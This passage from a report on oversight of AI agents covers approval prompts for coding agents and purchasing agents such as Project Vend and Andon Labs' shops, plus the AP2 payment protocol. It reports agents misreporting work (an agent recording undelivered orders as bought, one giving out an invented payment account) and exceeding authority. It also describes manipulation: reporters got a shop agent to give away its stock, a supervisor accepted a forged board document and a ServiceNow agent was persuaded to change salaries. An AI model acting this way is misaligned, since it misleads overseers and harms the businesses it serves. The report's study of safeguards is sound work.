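Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and verifies each action by hand when working on live cloud systems. An engineering manager at the health technology company Garner Health has set the checker not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these examples for its own website, so they show that this kind of human review is workable but not how many mistakes it stops.

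The advice assumes that people look harder when more is at stake. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% reported taking more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But Wu and colleagues found that, for six of seven types of action, the 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved requests without close review more often than other developers did. They may use agents more or rely on other safeguards, but working on a dangerous system doesn't seem to make people more careful at the prompt.

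It probably helps more to make production prompts rare and to require more than a click to approve them. A rule that forces a prompt only for changes to live systems would keep them rare, and unlike the sign-off rule reported at Amazon, it would apply no matter who or what wrote the change. Auto mode goes some way towards requiring more than a click. It blocks production deployments by default, and a programmer who wants to clear a block by message has to name the action and whatever makes it dangerous. For example, a message telling Claude that it can overwrite shared history must also name the branch.

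The programmer then has to supply the target instead of agreeing to the one on the screen, just as a nurse works out the dose before hearing a colleague's answer. If the agent has picked the wrong branch, its target won't match the programmer's. But the programmer can also open a list of recently blocked actions and approve one there with a click, without supplying the target.

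## AI agents that buy and pay

When an AI agent buys the wrong thing, the money goes to another company, which may not want to give it back, whereas a backup may restore a database that a coding agent deletes. Letting an agent choose the supplier, place the order and pay can also remove two protections against mistaken purchases.

One checkpoint, the division of duties, disappears if the same agent can add suppliers, approve invoices and release payments. PYMNTS considers this authority a bigger risk than an agent making things up. Dividing duties matters even though an agent has no use for stolen money, because it also limits what a criminal can achieve by deceiving one employee. Someone who gets a fake supplier past the clerk still needs the manager to approve the invoice. If one agent does both jobs, the criminal has to fool it only once.

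The other checkpoint is the buyer's review of the order before placing it. An employee who orders chairs on a website sees the basket and the total before clicking "buy", and may notice that the quantity is 400 instead of 40. If an agent completes the order by itself, no person sees that page.

### A month of running an office shop

The best-documented purchasing agent ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first month or so of the experiment, which Anthropic ran with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, using Claude Sonnet 3.7. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder, and took requests from Anthropic's staff in a chat channel.

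The agent was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, but it lost money. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had invented. It offered a 25% staff discount, although nearly all its customers were staff. When an employee questioned the discount, it announced it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online.

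The largest drop in the shop's value began when an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and other employees then wanted metal cubes too. The agent bought many of them and priced them below what it had paid, because it quoted prices without doing any research.

A manager who approved each purchase might not have prevented that loss, because customers wanted the cubes and the supplier's price may have been reasonable. The mistake was in the selling price, which the manager might not have seen. Software can easily compare the two prices.

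According to Anthropic, Andon Labs' employees restocked the fridge and, without the agent knowing, acted as its wholesaler. They presumably let bad orders through on purpose, since the aim was to see what the agent would do. So the losses are evidence of how an early 2025 model behaved with little supervision, but not of how many mistakes a human approver would have caught.

### Required procedures and a supervising agent

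Anthropic's December 2025 follow-up, also called *Project Vend*, reports much better results. The shop now rarely lost money in a given week, and it opened branches in New York and London. The agent ran on newer models and could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser, and collect a customer's money before ordering.

Anthropic counts required procedures among the most effective changes. When somebody asked for a new product, the agent had to look up the price and delivery time before answering. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic because the agent now used information it could have looked up all along.

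A supervising agent was less useful. Anthropic added a second agent as "chief executive" to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. But the supervisor approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item instead of part of it, as a discount does. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have become profitable in spite of the supervisor.

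Some of those approvals may have been right, because some customers probably deserved refunds. The better reason to doubt the supervisor is that both agents ran on the same model and, according to Anthropic, shared many blind spots. For example, when an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about a 1958 US law that bans such contracts.

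The shop's agent also tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, until an employee pointed out that it had no authority to employ people. In another case, it accepted an unsupported claim about a staff vote and announced that an employee was the new chief executive, so the project's overseers had to take back control.

The agent still couldn't pay for anything, because Anthropic withheld a payment interface so that it would always check with a person before buying. The improved results come from a shop with a human checkpoint on every purchase. Anthropic doesn't report how many purchases people refused, so that checkpoint may have prevented large losses or none. Nobody can separate the effects of the other changes either, because the models, tools and procedures all improved over the same months and customers got tired of pressing for discounts.

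Anthropic then let reporters at The Wall Street Journal test the agents. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters manipulated the shop's agent into giving away its entire stock. In one trick, the supervising agent accepted a fake board document that suspended its approval powers.

### Larger shops and real money

Andon Labs has since tried larger businesses. In 2026 it opened a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna a corporate credit card and $100,000. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes stock that included a knock-off Connect Four game, four copies of a book about mushrooms and a lot of candles. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* adds that Luna often reordered products that didn't sell.

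Another agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona ordering 120 eggs even though the café had no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas began displaying such purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. They noticed the mistakes because they knew the kitchen, but only after the café had bought the food.

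The newest test involved no human help. Andon Labs let three leading models each start five online businesses with $1,000 apiece, a bank account and a debit card (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 businesses lost money. The individual results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* add up to 12 sales and a loss of $2,742.

| Business | Starting money | Reported result |
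|---|---|---|
| San Francisco shop | $100,000 | $60,000 left by September 2026 |
| Stockholm café | More than $21,000 | Most of it spent by mid-May 2026, with about $5,700 in sales |
| 15 online businesses | $15,000 | $2,742 lost in 77 hours |

These losses include ordinary running costs, so they don't measure how badly the agents buy. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that running the AI often costs at least as much as the day's revenue. A café with so few customers would probably lose money under a human manager too. Nobody ran a comparable business with human buyers. In the online test, the model with the smallest average loss, $89 per business, sold nothing and spent little on advertising. The 77 hours were also a very short time for any new business to make a profit.

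Accounts also differ on how much people do. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs describes its shops as having no human decision-makers. But a reporter quoted by Slashdot wrote that people still had to "rubber stamp" Luna's decisions. A clerk there said it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. Both accounts could be accurate if the approvals are a formality and the clerk's judgement matters mainly after an order arrives.

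Lichtenberg also describes a test in which about 25 Fortune journalists asked an Andon Labs agent to buy supplies for a conference. The agent refused a request that one journalist had backed with a forged letter on hotel notepaper. But it lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before the conference. The supplies only just arrived in time. Comparing the agent's notes with the suppliers' confirmations would have exposed the missing orders, which a manager who read only the notes would have missed.

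Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, told Fortune that people couldn't do much better than AI at running a vending machine, and that a company like Walmart might be two years away from full replacement. These are his opinions and forecasts, and his company now offers a platform for running businesses with agents. Amazon Business, also a vendor, promotes "autonomous sourcing" that selects vendors and evaluates bids with little or no human oversight, and lists shorter buying cycles as a benefit. Its claims don't show that the agent chooses well.

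There is very little field evidence. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines with a little over $14,000 in total sales. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents traded employees' belongings without asking the owners to approve any deal, but only among colleagues. There don't seem to be any public figures on how often purchasing agents at ordinary companies order the wrong thing, choose a bad supplier or pay too much.

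### How a buyer gives permission to an agent

Some payment schemes try to replace the click on "buy" with a signed record of what the buyer agreed to. Google announced one, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025 and has since handed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops standards for secure logins. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls these records mandates. The seller receives a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and the companies that handle the payment receive a Payment Mandate, which covers what it may pay. Both carry a cryptographic signature, so the recipients can check who signed and whether anyone has altered the record.

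If the buyer is present, the agent fills the basket and the seller signs it. The buyer then sees the exact basket and total on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary software with no AI model. The buyer's confirmation, for example by fingerprint, signs mandates for that basket only. Before taking payment, the seller checks that the signed basket matches its own. A manipulated agent therefore can't show the buyer one basket and pay for another.

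If the buyer will be absent, the agent first states its interpretation of the request, and the buyer signs a set of limits, such as 40 chairs of either of two models, from either of two sellers, for no more than $9,000. This permission names the agent that may use it and should expire as soon as is practical. When the agent finds a suitable basket, it signs the purchase itself and sends both signed records. The seller checks the basket against the limits on items and sellers, and the payment companies check the limits on payment. Both must use ordinary code for these checks, much like the fixed rules that AWS recommends for sorting agents' actions.

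AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* also lets a seller insist that the buyer come back. One of its examples is an instruction to buy two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can check the number and price, but whether the seats are near enough depends on the venue and the buyer. A seller who isn't sure can ask the buyer to confirm. (Older descriptions of AP2 use the names Cart Mandate for approval of an exact basket and Intent Mandate for limits set in advance.)

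### Errors that fit within the limits

| Error | Limits set in advance | A look at the basket |
|---|---|---|
| 400 chairs instead of 40 | Stop it if they fix the quantity | Stops it if the buyer reads the quantity |
| An unknown seller | Stop it if they list the sellers | Stops it if the buyer notices the name |
| A total over budget | Stop it | Stops it if the buyer reads the total |
| 120 eggs for a café with no stove | Miss it if eggs are allowed and affordable | Stops it if the person knows the kitchen |
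| A price within budget but far above other sellers' | Miss it | Stops it only if the person knows the usual price |
| Metal cubes that the shop will sell below cost | Miss it | Misses it unless the screen also shows the selling price |

Limits work best when the buyer already knows exactly what to buy, and they stop fewer mistakes the more useful the agent is at choosing. If a buyer lists two chair models and a quantity, the agent only has to find a good price and place the order. But an agent authorised by a café owner to buy "food, up to $500 a week" makes nearly every decision itself, and the eggs would be within its limit.

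A signature also only proves that the buyer agreed. If a criminal persuades the buyer to add a fake supplier to the list of sellers, every signature will be genuine, much as the Bangladesh Bank orders were properly authenticated. A call-back could still expose the fraud.

How well checking the basket works depends on who checks and how often. Somebody buying one pair of shoes will probably notice the wrong size. An employee who approves 200 baskets a day is in much the same position as Anthropic's testers, who rejected only about one dangerous command in seven. The baristas in Stockholm could have stopped the egg order by glancing at it, while a manager at head office might have approved it as a normal purchase for a café.

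### Who pays for a wrong purchase

Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the legal protections for payments by AI agents "murky". American rules mostly depend on whether somebody used an account without permission. Under the Truth in Lending Act, a credit card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use. Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, also limits losses from unauthorised payments. But it generally doesn't treat a payment as unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it access to the account. Both rules were written with people in mind, and it isn't clear how far they apply when the customer has given software that access.

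If an agent buys the wrong chairs within its limits, the buyer will probably bear the cost unless the seller accepts a return. If the agent orders the right chairs and the seller sends different ones, the buyer can dispute the charge as usual. If the order broke the signed limits and the seller charged for it anyway, the buyer has good evidence that they didn't authorise it. The hardest case is probably one where the agent misunderstood a vague chat instruction and there were no signed limits.

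Companies have less protection than consumers, because Regulation E doesn't cover business accounts. Britain's reimbursement rule for authorised fraud wouldn't help much either, because it isn't fraud when an agent orders the wrong chairs from an honest seller.

AP2 sets out how to verify the mandates as evidence in a dispute, but resolving disputes is outside its scope. It lists the user, the agent's developer, the seller and the payment companies among those who might be accountable. *Protocol Deep Dive*, a summary of an earlier version, mentions an illustrative liability table that treated an agent's wrong picks differently depending on whether the user had approved them.

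If approving a basket makes the buyer responsible for it, sellers and banks will have a reason to ask for approval even if nobody checks the basket. The approval would then determine who bears the loss without making a wrong purchase much less likely.

### Dividing an agent's powers

In 2025, security staff at the business software company ServiceNow persuaded one of the company's AI agents, built for routine HR requests, to change employees' salaries. According to *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026), the agent had access to a function that could write to the salary records, although it wasn't supposed to use it. Without that access, the agent couldn't have changed a salary, however persuasive the request.

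Likewise, a purchasing agent that reads suppliers' emails is safer if it has no way to change a bank account than if it is only told never to do so. Cross recommends letting agents prepare high-risk actions, such as financial transactions, and having a person release them. Each agent should also have a named owner, and changes to its instructions or tools should be tested and approved like any other software change.

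Finance products and experiments already divide the work in similar ways. Anthropic's shop agent could choose products but not pay for them, and the BILL and Payouts.com agents leave some decisions to people. But these are individual designs, described mostly by the companies that made them, and they don't show how many finance departments divide the work this way or how much fraud and error it prevents.

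At the company buying chairs, one agent could compare sellers and draft the order, with no power to add suppliers or pay. An employee would approve each new supplier and confirm any change of bank account with a call-back. A separate payment agent could pay invoices that match an approved order, but only to accounts the employee had confirmed. The person who can raise the payment limit should be somebody who neither approves suppliers nor places orders.

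Splitting buying and paying between two agents doesn't help much if one accepts the other's output without checking it. A purchasing agent that has accepted a forged invoice may pass on the criminal's account number with a convincing explanation, and a payment agent built on the same model may well accept it. The payment agent should take the account number from the confirmed supplier record and have no permission to edit that record. The split also fails if one administrator can change both agents' permissions, because that person could add a fake supplier and pay it without involving anyone else.
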